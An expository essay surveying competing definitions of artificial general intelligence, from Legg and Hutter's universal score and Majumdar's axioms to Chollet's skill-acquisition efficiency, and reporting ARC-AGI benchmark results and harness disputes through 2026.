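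Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can affect an agent's score. They take a legitimate set of weights, shrink them all by the same factor and give the freed weight to one environment. Every environment keeps some weight, so the new set is still "universal" in the technical sense. In the environment they choose, one first action brings a reward of 1 forever and another brings 0 forever. If that environment gets 99.9% of the weight, an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on its first move.

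An environment can penalize whichever first move a particular agent makes. Leike and Hutter apply this to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine but could not run on any real computer. When scored using a suitably chosen machine, AIXI gets close to 0 while other agents get close to 1. They also prove that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes with the right choice of machine.

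AIXI also uses the weights as its initial beliefs about the world, so a bad machine can ruin its behaviour as well as its score. Leike and Hutter construct beliefs under which any departure from a fixed routine probably leads to zero reward forever. AIXI sees no evidence against this belief while it follows the routine, so it never tries anything else unless it expects almost no reward from the routine. Prediction doesn't have this problem, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent doesn't see what would have followed an action it didn't take. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the machine adds only a fixed number of errors when the task is to predict a computable sequence.

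Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to require a short translation between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. This requirement also wouldn't exclude every bad machine. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that makes AIXI keep following its routine whenever the expected reward is above 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine.

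These results show that including every task doesn't remove the choice, because whoever picks the reference machine decides how much each task counts. They leave open whether switching between reasonable-looking machines would change real agents' scores much.

### What "no free lunch" shows

A definition could try to stay neutral by giving every task the same weight. This is possible when the number of tasks is finite, but then no learner does better overall than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known "no free lunch" theorem, about optimisation methods, in 1997. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the version for learning, in which every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible target functions.

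Which prediction rule does better can depend on how often each sequence comes up. Suppose a learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and predicts the third. Each opening pair can be followed by 0 or 1, so any rule that makes a definite prediction is right for four of the eight possible sequences and wrong for the other four. If all eight are equally common, "repeat the last bit" does no better than "switch to the other bit". But if 000 and 111 each come up twice as often as any other sequence, repeating is right 60% of the time and switching 40%.

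The theorem shows that one learner can beat another only if some tasks matter more or come up more often. It doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible, because a uniform average covers every possible function, and most of those have no pattern to find. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem doesn't apply to their score because their weights aren't uniform. They allowed that some other theorem might limit the scores of agents that real computers can run, but they knew of none.

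In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, use the theorem to draw a stronger conclusion, that any definition of AGI covering everything computable is infeasible. They also restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has none left for any of them.

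That is a different argument, since the theorem isn't about energy. The argument also depends on each task needing its own share, but one skill can serve many tasks, as arithmetic serves both shopkeepers and astronomers. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Their argument is more convincing as a case for specialists. They doubt that one system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match the best protein-folding program. Perhaps it wouldn't, but a system can be adequate at many jobs without being the best at any of them.

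### Majumdar's nine axioms

Majumdar makes the choice of tasks part of the definition. An agent is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution that sets how often each task comes up, a scoring method, and a budget for computing, memory, practice, time and tools. The agent must then satisfy nine axioms.

| Axiom | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | reach a set score on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution |
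| Adaptivity | reach a set score on nearly all of them after limited practice at the task |
| Transfer | do better on new tasks, by a set margin, after practising on others |
| Compositionality | nearly always manage a combination of two tasks if it can do both separately, without an explosion in resources |
| Robustness | nearly always keep roughly the same score after any permitted change, such as a rewording |
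| Autonomy | do well on nearly all tasks that people set as high-level goals |
| Tool use | do better, by a set margin, with tools than without |
| Calibration | state a confidence that matches how often it succeeds |
| Constraint adherence | rarely break specified limits, and combine this with competence |

The breadth axiom is P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. With θ = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the agent must score at least 0.7 on at least 95% of the tasks drawn.

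This definition excludes the router and the limit-breaker, which were hard to exclude on breadth alone. The router fails the transfer axiom, which Majumdar included to rule out a collection of independent skills. The limit-breaker fails constraint adherence if the spending cap is among the specified limits. The result for the fixed-weights agent depends on whether its original training counts as practice on other tasks.

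If scores run from 0 to 1, the tool-use axiom oddly denies AGI status to an agent that already scores 1 on everything without tools, because tools can't improve its scores. The transfer axiom likewise excludes an agent that needs no practice. Majumdar could avoid this by requiring improvement only where it is possible.

Majumdar describes the tasks as heterogeneous, but the formulas don't require the distribution to be broad. If the distribution consisted entirely of running a single chemical reactor, a narrow controller would satisfy the breadth axiom. Naming a distribution makes a claim of AGI precise, but the tasks in it must also be varied enough for "general" to be a fair description.

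### What Majumdar's proofs establish

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can be AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, and makes each the only task in its own distribution. If the pass mark lies between the two scores, the agent passes under one distribution and fails under the other. This is correct for the breadth axiom, and it is true of averages generally, just as a student's mean mark depends on which exams count. The proof has a gap when applied to the whole definition, because Majumdar doesn't check that the agent satisfies the transfer and tool-use axioms on the task it does well.

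Majumdar's conclusion that no notion of AGI is independent of a task distribution goes further than the proof. A definition could require an agent to pass every task in the family, however often each one comes up. One of Majumdar's own theorems implies this by showing that an agent's lowest average over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar grants that this worst-case standard is well defined, but objects that no agent could meet it for a rich family of tasks, and that adding one hostile task would ruin any agent's score. Those are good reasons not to use it. Even this standard requires somebody to decide which tasks belong to the family.

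Another theorem concerns small changes to the task distribution. Suppose the breadth axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks, and an agent currently fails none. If a tester replaces 6% of the distribution with a task the agent can't do, it no longer qualifies. Majumdar describes such changes as "arbitrarily small", but in this example the change has to exceed 5%. A much smaller change would disqualify only an agent already near the limit. One that fails 4.9% of tasks would stop qualifying after a change of just over 0.1%. Every pass mark has this effect on borderline cases, and the effect doesn't show that an agent well above the mark is fragile.

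The theorem on robustness has a similar flaw. Majumdar argues that an agent fails the robustness axiom if a permitted change to the tasks lowers its score by more than the allowed amount on any share of them, however small. That follows only if the axiom allows no such drops. If it allows them on 5% of tasks, an agent with such drops on only 1% still satisfies it.

Majumdar also limits how far an agent's performance on new tasks can be expected to differ from its performance in practice. After an agent has practised on n tasks, the expected gap between its average score on those tasks and its average on new ones is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information about the practice tasks the agent has absorbed. With I = 2 and n = 400, the gap is at most 0.1. A small I means a small gap, so the practice score is a better guide to the score on new tasks. This contradicts Majumdar's inference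 that good results in practice can't reliably establish broad transfer when I is small. The formula also doesn't limit how high both scores can be.

The undecidability result is the most ambitious. It relies on Rice's theorem, which covers any property that concerns what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Majumdar treats being AGI as one of these properties. If it is, no computable procedure can correctly decide for every agent whether it is AGI, and no agent can contain such a procedure to certify itself. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement plans fail if they require an AI to verify that its successor is AGI.

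Rice's theorem is about programs in general, including those that never stop, but Majumdar's agents must stay within fixed limits on time and computing. For a finite family of tasks, a tester can run each agent on every task until it finishes or exceeds its budget, and then compute the score. An infinite family might still make the question undecidable, but that would need a separate proof.

Even if the result holds, it rules out only a procedure that is exactly right about every agent. It still allows proofs about particular agents and statistical evidence. If an agent passes 300 randomly drawn tasks without a failure, a tester can be fairly confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below 1%, since an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 less than one time in twenty. An AI could test its successor in the same way.

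Majumdar also says that a forecast of AGI is a category error if it doesn't specify the tasks. The point about averages is enough to support that claim, and a forecaster can answer the objection by naming the tasks.

### Whether humans are general

Most breadth definitions take human abilities as their model of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because humans aren't general either. Their argument has four steps:

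1. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world.
2. People are poor at many tasks outside that range, even at their best.
3. They don't notice, because they judge ability by human standards.
4. An intelligence with such limits isn't general.

They support the claim about evolution with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. They also use chess to show how poor human abilities can be. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. Some animals find their way by echolocation, which people can't do at a high level.

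The chess example shows that people are far from the highest possible level of skill, but generality is about the range of tasks. The example even counts against the paper's own description of people as adapting well within the range of tasks they evolved for, since people learned chess and calculus, which their ancestors didn't need to survive. The claim about blind spots is more persuasive, because people can't easily notice that they are unable to solve a kind of problem they have never met.

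Most of the disagreement is over what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues think that a definition limited to human tasks, or to economically valuable ones, contradicts itself by using the word. But "general" doesn't ordinarily mean "including everything"; a general store, for example, sells only some kinds of goods. They reply to the charge of quibbling by arguing that the wrong word can misdirect a whole field, for example by making imitation of people its goal. Their replacement goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is also limited to certain tasks, those with "utility", a term they leave undefined.

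Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already replied to LeCun on X in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they objected that he confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said that the brain, like a Turing machine, is general in that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. Real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

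The comparison with a Turing machine doesn't establish general intelligence, because an ordinary home computer could also run any program, given unlimited time and memory, and that doesn't make it intelligent. The answer about possible functions doesn't rule out general intelligence either, because most of those functions have no pattern. Failing to memorise a trillion random numbers is a limitation, but not an obvious lack of general intelligence.

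*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, another reply to LeCun, distinguishes generality from universality without assuming unlimited resources. It defines universality as competence at every possible task, which no limited agent can have, and generality as the capacity to become competent in new domains through learning and abstraction. It also describes generality as "interpretation-preserving adaptability". People have this capacity to a considerable degree, and they extend it with written proofs, symbols and tools that let them reason well beyond the limits of intuition.

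This is a better answer to LeCun, because a person who can't yet do something may still be able to learn it. It still depends partly on the choice of tasks, since people learn some new domains easily and others hardly at all. A researcher who tests the capacity to learn with unfamiliar card games may rank systems differently from one who uses unfamiliar languages.

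## Definitions by ability to learn

Under a learning definition, a system is AGI if it can acquire new skills well enough, regardless of what it can already do. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the most detailed version. Chollet disregards existing skill because developers can make a system good at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, even if the system could never have learned that task by itself.

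The difference between skill and intelligence is easy to overlook because skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays well must have learned it and could probably have learned other things too. A chess program may play well without having learned anything, and Chollet argues that in that case the intelligence was its programmers'.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

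Chollet distinguishes a learner, which he calls the "intelligent system", from the "skill program" it produces by training on a task. The skill program then handles new situations without the learner's help. For a neural network that plays a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. In Chollet's account, only the learner has intelligence.

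He defines that intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. His formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- T is any task in a chosen scope.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at T, and ω is the value placed on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training. The sum covers only those that bring the system up to θ, and p(C) is the probability of each.
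- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far success in new situations requires something other than what worked in training.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system starts with.
- E is experience, the relevant new information it receives in training.

Chollet measures the last three by the length of programs. Suppose the shortest program that is good enough at a task is 1,000 bits long. Someone who had the learner's initial code might need only 800 more bits to specify that program, so the priors are 0.2. Someone who also had the shortest program that does perfectly in training might need only 600, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. (Chollet's text calls this the fraction that the training program explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained, which is what his argument needs.)

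His example of difficulty uses points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The rule "true if greater than zero" is very short and fits both points, but it fails on a later point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program, which stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one, labels −0.1 correctly.

If one ignores the values, thresholds and probabilities, a single task contributes GD / (P + E):

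| Learner | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Program with the solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two learners could have received the same lessons. Suppose these contain 100 relevant bits, repeated eight times. The fast learner absorbs the bits on the first pass, so the repeats contain nothing new to it and add nothing to its experience. The slow learner absorbs them only on the eighth pass, so all eight count toward its experience. Both end with the same skill. Neither has received all 1,000 bits of the shortest solution, but any program that is good enough will do.

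The result depends on when the test begins. If it begins today, an experienced accountant's training counts as prior knowledge, so she would score close to zero for learning accountancy, but this doesn't mean she has become less intelligent since school. To compare people with machines, Chollet recommends tasks that require only the knowledge people are probably born with, such as the knowledge that objects persist and agents have goals, and some elementary arithmetic and geometry. The systems should also be tested on the same range of tasks, with the same skill threshold. The system that needs less experience to reach the threshold is then the more intelligent one.

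The formula doesn't include how much computing, time or energy the learner uses, though Chollet suggests that others could add these. If two systems learn a task equally well from the same five examples, they get the same score even if one takes a minute on a laptop and the other needs a data centre for a month. Chollet doesn't claim that his is the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole of this broad concept reduces to it.

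### Learning with too little knowledge and time

Wang includes scarce resources in the definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains what "insufficient" means: the system has limited memory and processing time, must work in real time, and must be open to tasks that its builders did not specify in advance. Adapting means using past experience to predict what will happen and dividing limited resources among unlimited demands.

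Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* contrasts intelligent systems with "instinctive" ones, which always give the same solution to the same problem. Conventional computer programs and many simple animals are instinctive in this sense. An intelligent system's solutions change as it gains experience, but they need not succeed. *On the universal definition of intelligence* notes that adaptation in Wang's sense refers more to effort than to outcome. For example, a doctor who meets an unknown disease may make the best possible use of what she knows, and the patient may still die.

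Wang also allows for degrees of intelligence. If a system is more intelligent than 30 of 40 comparable systems, its degree of intelligence is 30/40, or 0.75. This is a relative rank, so it depends on which systems are compared. If ten less intelligent systems are added to the comparison, the same system's degree rises to 40/50, or 0.8, even though the system itself has not changed.

Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, states a similar idea in words, as numbered axioms and definitions. The first axiom is that any intelligent system can learn. The second is that an intelligent system has limited memory and speed, in theory as well as in practice. A system adapts if its performance tends to improve while its environment is fairly stable, and if its internal state changes in certain directions. Xu defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and general intelligence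 as the ability to do so in an open environment, where the future may not resemble the past and nobody has fixed the set of problems beforehand. An AGI is a computer that has this general ability and satisfies "certain principles".

Xu replaces Wang's "insufficient" with "limited" so that the definition includes ordinary machine learning. A neural network that learns to recognise cats may have enough data and computing power, but both are still limited. Xu counts the network as intelligent during training but not during testing. For general intelligence, the difference between the two words nearly disappears, because limited resources are bound to be insufficient in an open environment.

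Both definitions exclude some learners that Chollet would admit. He gives the example of an engine that writes a program to solve each puzzle it is given. For simplicity, he assumes that a learner starts each new task with a blank state, so the engine could score very well while keeping nothing from one puzzle to the next. If it involves no randomness, it will do exactly the same work whenever it gets the same puzzle, which makes it instinctive in Wang's terms. It would probably fail Xu's test as well, since its performance never improves over a run of puzzles, though one could argue that it adapts within each puzzle.

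Xu also excludes an idealised learner with unlimited memory and time, because it never has to decide what to forget. Such a learner might need very few examples, and Chollet's formula would not penalise it for the computation it uses. No such machine exists, so the exclusion affects theoretical agents like AIXI more than real ones.

Another weakness of Xu's definition of AGI is that it sets no minimum level of adaptation. A machine that improved very slowly at everything would satisfy the part about adaptation. The "certain principles" might exclude it, but Xu deliberately leaves them open so that researchers can agree on the rest of the definition while debating the principles. Two people could therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular learning machine is AGI.

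### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which sets a very high level for the system to reach. The system must be able to adapt until it exceeds humans at any task they can do, and to learn useful tasks they can't do. It doesn't have to be good at any of these tasks at first.

The measure is how fast the system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as a practical advantage of learning definitions in general, because adaptation time is a single obvious quantity, while a definition based on what a system can already do needs an ever-growing list of tests. They describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling such a system "general", which they tie to their view that humans aren't general either. They also reject human performance as the standard for progress, because systems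 that learn by playing against themselves can surpass it without imitating anyone.

Learning speed depends partly on hardware and prior knowledge. The same learner may learn in half the time on hardware that is twice as fast, although it still needs just as many examples. A system that already knows most of a task will also appear to adapt quickly. Chollet's formula does not penalize slow hardware and counts prior knowledge against the learner, so it can rank systems in the opposite order from a measure of speed. A machine that needed 500 years to surpass people at each task would satisfy the wording of the definition but score very poorly on speed.

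Learning definitions can also leave unclear what has to do the adapting. Goldfeder and colleagues want specialists, yet their definition describes something that can adapt to any human task. Chollet's separation of learner from skill program offers one way to reconcile the two, since one learner could produce a separate specialist for each job. If a different team of engineers builds each specialist, though, most of the adaptability belongs to the engineers. The router, which sends tasks to thousands of narrow programs, fails learning definitions because someone else has to write each new program.

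### Adaptation by a whole system

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Michael Timothy Bennett objects to measuring the learner separately from its body and surroundings. Software runs on hardware, the hardware acts on an environment, and success is decided in that environment, often by whoever built the system. He writes the result as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware and f₃ the environment. Changing f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure while the software stays the same. For example, a program that steers a wheeled robot well may fail in a robot with legs. Bennett calls treating intelligence as a property of software alone "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind from body.

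He makes the same complaint about Chollet's formula and Legg and Hutter's score, because both depend on the choice of reference machine. The complaint is weaker against Chollet's formula, where three bits out of 1,000 change a fraction by only 0.003, while three bits can reverse a ranking by Legg and Hutter's score. But a strange enough reference machine could have the whole solution built in, and small differences could add up because experience is a sum over many steps.

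Bennett's alternative treats body, environment and goals together as a task. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes, and some others. He means this to include how much data and energy a system needs. For example, if "mend a chair after watching three tables being mended" and "mend a chair after watching thirty" count as different tasks, the more efficient learner can do both.

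Many pairs of systems cannot be ranked on this account. If one can do tasks 1, 2 and 3 and another can do only 3 and 4, neither covers everything the other does. Bennett's threshold is that an AGI adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, so a machine that outdid every scientist at research but couldn't learn to judge wine by smell would not strictly meet it, unless that task were excluded from the comparison.

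Bennett's scientist must be able to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Bennett thinks this also requires autonomy and motives. These two requirements go beyond a definition based only on learning, since a student can learn very well from experiments that a teacher has chosen.

Bennett also thinks a learner adapts better if it prefers the explanation that rules out the least while still meeting the requirements. Many researchers instead prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the least restrictive explanation improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest. Binary arithmetic is a small test, so this doesn't show that the advantage would hold for other kinds of work, such as law or plumbing.

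### Whether generality comes in degrees

Most of these accounts treat generality as a matter of degree. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues from Chollet's definition that a more efficient learner can acquire a wider range of skills, so becoming more intelligent also means becoming more general.

Some AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, think instead that generality is a single internal algorithm that a system either has or lacks. They compare it to the property that lets a computer run any program, given enough memory and time. A computer also either has this property or lacks it, and more memory can't fix the limits of a machine that narrowly misses it.

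In their view, people have the general algorithm because they can mentally model anything that mathematics can describe, at least with the help of pen and paper. People do this by inventing abstractions. For example, someone who can't follow every trade in a market can still think about "the market". The world has too much detail for anyone to hold in mind, so any agent that copes with all of it would need to invent abstractions too.

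A system without the algorithm can adapt only in ways its existing procedures allow. If a user tells it that "blorp" equals −1 and asks for blorp plus 3, it will answer 2 by putting the new word into a procedure it already has for variables. With enough procedures, including procedures for choosing procedures, it might seem inventive for a long time. On this view, a system starts to be general when it can build new procedures for itself.

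The algorithm could appear suddenly but have little effect at first, because the older procedures might still control most of the system's behaviour. The system's abilities would then grow gradually. Supporters conclude that behaviour alone won't easily distinguish a weak AGI from a very capable system that lacks the algorithm.

The comparison with computers shows that some abilities are all-or-nothing, but it doesn't show that generality is one of them. Very simple devices can run any program, so the comparison also suggests that the threshold for general thinking might be just as low. If so, machines could have crossed it decades ago, and every later improvement would be a matter of degree. The blind spots that Goldfeder and colleagues describe also make it hard to check whether there is anything people can't understand. People once thought that chess and language each needed general intelligence,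 until engineers built machines that could handle them by other means.

The two views can also be combined. Suppose each new idea a system has leads on average to r further ideas. The total number from one starting idea is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the total is 2, with r = 0.9 it is 10, and with r = 0.99 it is 100. At r = 1 it grows without limit. If r improved steadily, the total would rise gradually for a long time and then abruptly, as if it had crossed a threshold. Nobody has shown that real systems behave this way, but the example shows that evidence of gradual progress doesn't rule out a sharp change later.

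If generality is a single algorithm, efficiency is the wrong thing to measure, because whether a system is AGI would depend on whether it has the algorithm, not on how fast it learns. The algorithm would be one of the principles that Xu leaves open. Supporters of this view describe what the algorithm does in more detail than how it works, so nobody could yet inspect a system to check whether it has the algorithm.

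### The quick learner and the fixed-weights agent

Breadth definitions exclude the quick learner on its first day, but it scores very well on Chollet's formula because its priors and experience are both small. It also satisfies Wang's definition as long as it works with limited time and memory. It becomes competent within a few hours, but to count as superhuman adaptable intelligence it must eventually surpass the best people. Bennett would also ask whether it can choose its own experiments.

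The fixed-weights agent, like the program with the solution built in, scores close to zero by Chollet's formula on work similar to its training. It could score higher on unfamiliar work. The formula refers to changes in a system's state, not necessarily in its weights, so the text an agent has read during a conversation may count as such a change. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of adaptation, called in-context learning, is learning in the full sense.

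Whether the agent meets Xu's definition depends largely on how long one observes it. Over an afternoon, its work may improve as it reads corrections, and its internal state also changes. Over a year, it doesn't improve, because it begins each conversation from the same point. Wang's requirement that solutions change with experience also gives different results over these two periods, so a definition based on learning needs to state how long the learning must last.

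### The objection from competence

A company that buys an AI system to draft contracts wants good contracts and may not care how the system learned to write them. If the fixed-weights agent drafts better contracts than the quick learner can after a week of study, the company should buy the agent. A definition that ranks the quick learner higher can seem irrelevant to that decision.

Chollet accepts part of this. He considers skill at a task a good measure when the task, as originally specified, is all that anyone wants from the system. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, proposes giving task success a slightly larger role in the definition, partly because this is closer to how people use "intelligence" when describing animals and human experts. That seems a reasonable correction to a definition based mostly on effort, since few people would call an animal clever if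 it made the best use of everything it knew but never solved anything.

But tasks change, and a buyer who expects this has a practical reason to care about learning. If 2% of a department's tasks are replaced by unfamiliar ones every month, fewer than half of the original tasks remain after three years. An agent that can't learn becomes steadily less useful, while the quick learner needs a few hours for each new task.

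The seller could also replace the agent with a newly trained version every few months. For the customer, this may work just as well as an agent that learns on the job. The learning would happen in the developer's training process, where engineers decide what to include. The objection therefore shows that users don't always need a system that learns, but it doesn't show that the agent itself is good at learning. Replacing the agent also doesn't help with tasks that come up before the next version is ready.

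### The range of things to learn

A system that learns quickly is not general if it can learn only one kind of thing. For example, a machine might master any board game in minutes but be unable to learn anything else. It could become ten times as efficient at learning board games without getting any closer to learning French, which counts against the argument that more efficient learners are automatically more general.

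Chollet's formula accounts for range through the scope of tasks, so the result depends on who sets that scope. He calls the valuable tasks that a given system can learn its "intelligent system scope." Suppose the board-game machine scores 2.0 on each of ten games and zero on each of ten languages, while a second machine scores 1.2 on all twenty, and every task has the same value and threshold. The board-game machine averages 2.0 to the second machine's 1.2 if each is scored only on the tasks it can learn, but 1.0 to 1.2 if both are scored on all twenty. Chollet therefore requires a shared scope for comparisons, and that scope has to be varied for "general" to mean much.

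Some learning definitions state explicitly how wide a range a system must be able to learn. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes an early account of AGI as a system that can autonomously acquire "an extremely wide range" of knowledge and skills. Wang and Xu rely on openness instead. Xu argues that a system able to adapt to an open environment can learn to do a wide range of tasks. That holds only if the environment presents different kinds of task. A weather forecasting system faces a future that may not resemble the past, but it could adapt to every change in the climate and still only forecast the weather. Xu excludes such cases by requiring that the problems have no clear boundaries set in advance, so this definition also depends on range.

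A definition based on learning still needs a range of tasks, but they are tasks the system could learn, and the tester doesn't have to list everything it should already know. A sample of unfamiliar tasks may be enough. Somebody has to choose the sample, and Chollet chose puzzles made of small coloured grids.

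## What tests of learning have found

Chollet published his puzzles in 2019 together with his definition and named them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded with Mike Knoop, now runs three tests. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. Each grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might drop every object to the bottom or delete everything except the largest shape. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second.

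*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest test, explains how this design resists prior training. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another. The puzzles provide only a handful of examples, too few for the usual statistical training. They require no language or schooling, only the innate knowledge that Chollet recommends for comparing people with machines. The foundation also keeps the official scoring puzzles private.

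The puzzles remained hard for several years. The winning program in a 2020 contest scored about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the examples in the puzzle it is solving. Language models began to do well only when they could reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. Models that answer without this reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

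ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles look like those in the first test but take several steps of reasoning, often with more than one rule. The foundation tried them on more than 400 untrained people to check that people can solve every one. They took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first test. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the best entry in that year's contest got 24%. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how the top systems in the contest proposed an answer, checked it against feedback and tried again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That matched the previous top score, at a slightly higher cost.

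### Games without instructions

The first two tests supply the learner with examples, but in ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the learner has to find them. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the learner could pick up in earlier ones.

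The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too alike if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help less.

For the human comparison, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, with one attempt each and no instructions, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished every level, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the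 game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each completed level it is

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of moves in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system took. If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 20, it gets 25%. It can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, and thinking between moves costs nothing. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that matched the baseline on the first level and never finished the second would get 1/15 of the marks, or about 7%.

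The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players. In an April revision of its paper, the foundation instead uses roughly the median player among those who finished the level, which is easier to match but still excludes people who gave up.

### Scores from March to September 2026

| Date | Model | Score on private games |
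|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| by July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Both results for Astra, an OpenAI model, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day the model launched. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Once the leading models work out how a game functions, they generally play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems that could solve the games to still need many more moves than a person.

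The AI run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of its 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses. Neither the test's score nor Chollet's formula accounts for this difference in cost.

### Whether memory software is part of the learner

A language model doesn't retain its last move by itself. Before each move, the harness (the software around the model) sends it a text with all the information it will have about the game so far. In the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier moves. When the history gets too long, the adapter replaces part of it with a summary, a step called compaction.

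OpenAI had argued for these two features in July. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 pictures at one character per cell. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

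The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with the 30.2% for Opus 5, but Opus 5 got its score on the harder private games. According to the article, Chollet responded that he accepts general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for this test, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the test.

That rule fits his formula, which counts prior knowledge against the learner. A harness with built-in strategies for the games adds prior knowledge, while a general way of storing history adds none about these games. Such strategies can transfer poorly. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built around three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

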